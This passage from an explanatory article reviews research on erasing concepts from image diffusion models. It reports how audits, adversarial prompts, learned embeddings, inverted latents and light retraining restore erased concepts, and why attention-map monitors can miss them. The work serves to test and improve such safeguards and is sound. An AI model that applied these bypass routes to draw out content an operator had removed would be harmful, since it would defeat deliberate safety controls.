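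Each model generates its own picture, so cat features may respond more weakly in the edited model partly because its picture no longer contains a cat. For one combination, cats and UCE, the researchers gave both models identical latents. The responses were still weaker in the edited model, but the new selection shared only about eight of its 30 features with the original one. The researchers did not generate images with the new selection.

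Measuring how much the edit weakened a feature may add little once we know that the feature responds to the concept. Features chosen with SAeUron's score, which doesn't use the edited model, produced the concept in 35% of images on average, compared with 40% for the features the audit chose under the better block rule. In a closely matched comparison on cats and UCE, SAeUron's features produced 21 detections in 48 images, compared with eight for the audit's features.

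### How far to trust the audit

Shi and colleagues describe their main results as exploratory because they reused test scenes and made some design choices after seeing test results. They then froze the procedure and tested it on new scenes, with cats as the erased concept and UCE as the erasure method. The detector found cats in seven of 48 images, compared with none in the control and 21 for the original model. The effect is real, but the difference of about 15 percentage points from the control is smaller than the 20-point margin they had set.

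The detector also counts fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. Some restored bicycles filled the frame and replaced the person in the prompt. Three people judged a sample of the cat images and found a recognisable cat in the scene described in 10 of 20, compared with 1 of 20 in the control. A small test on FLUX.1-schnell gave 11 detections in 48 images, compared with 8 in the control, so there is little evidence yet that the audit works on diffusion transformers.

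A negative result is even less informative, because the audit misses many concepts that can still be restored. An existing test that optimises its input with example pictures restored the concept in 56 of the 67 combinations, while the audit restored it in 22 with the same block rule. An operator can therefore use the audit to show that an erasure is fragile, but not to certify that a concept is gone.

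### Learned embeddings and inverted latents

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao et al., 2025) tests inputs that ordinary image tools already use. Personalisation tools learn an embedding from a user's pictures. Editing tools often convert an uploaded picture into a noisy latent by running the sampler in reverse, then generate from that "inverted" latent. The study covers ESD, UCE and Receler, which includes training against adversarial prompts. The erased concepts are ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, and an object detector checks each image.

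| Share of images showing the concept | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no erasure | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

In the hardest condition, where the tester has full access to the edited model, learned embeddings and inverted latents produced a rate above 90% for methods without adversarial training.

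If a model returns an erased concept from an inverted latent, that is weak evidence that it can still generate the concept unaided. The latent already contains most of the uploaded picture, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could return an airplane by reconstructing the upload. The result still matters to a service that doesn't want its editor to return unsafe pictures. A learned embedding provides stronger evidence because it contains much less. It sets no layout and is used with fresh noise, so the model has to supply most of the image.

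Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that concepts returned after minimal retraining for all six erasure methods it tested.

### Closing the remaining routes

Defenders of erasure could argue that these results show the limits of text-based edits, and that a better method could target the remaining routes. Receler's results support this for adversarial text, since the erased concept appeared at nearly the same rate with ordinary and adversarial prompts. STEREO also resisted learned embeddings, but it damaged other concepts far more than UCE did. When Lu and colleagues gave STEREO a more developed unfinished image, the erased concept's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2%.

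Weng and colleagues instead repair the image during generation, using a method called IRECE. At one chosen step, it uses cross-attention maps for the erased concept to find the matching region of the latent. It replaces that region with random noise, and the edited model completes the picture. In the hardest test with inverted latents, this reduced how often the concept appeared by up to 40% while preserving image quality. If the concept initially appeared in 90% of images, it would still appear in at least half of them after the repair.

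IRECE takes its maps from the original model, so the operator has to keep a copy that can still generate the concept. That is feasible for a hosted service but not for a public release.

### A dark map after erasure

An edited model may still be able to draw unsafe content even when the attention map for the unsafe word is dark. In the example with "dog", "ball" and "grass", suppose an edit lowers the score for "dog" from 2 to −2. Its weight falls from 0.665 to about 0.035, and its map goes dark. The edit has changed only how the layer processes that word. The layers that turn image features into fur and legs are unchanged, and a learned embedding or an uploaded picture can still activate them. Neither needs the word "dog" in the prompt, so an operator who checked only the map for "dog" would miss both.

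A bright map is equally inconclusive. ESD-u leaves the cross-attention weights unchanged, so a word can keep its bright map in a model that no longer draws the concept. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* found this kind of mismatch in edited models. An operator who keeps an attention-based monitor after erasure would therefore have to recalibrate it against finished images from the edited model, generated from every type of input the service accepts.
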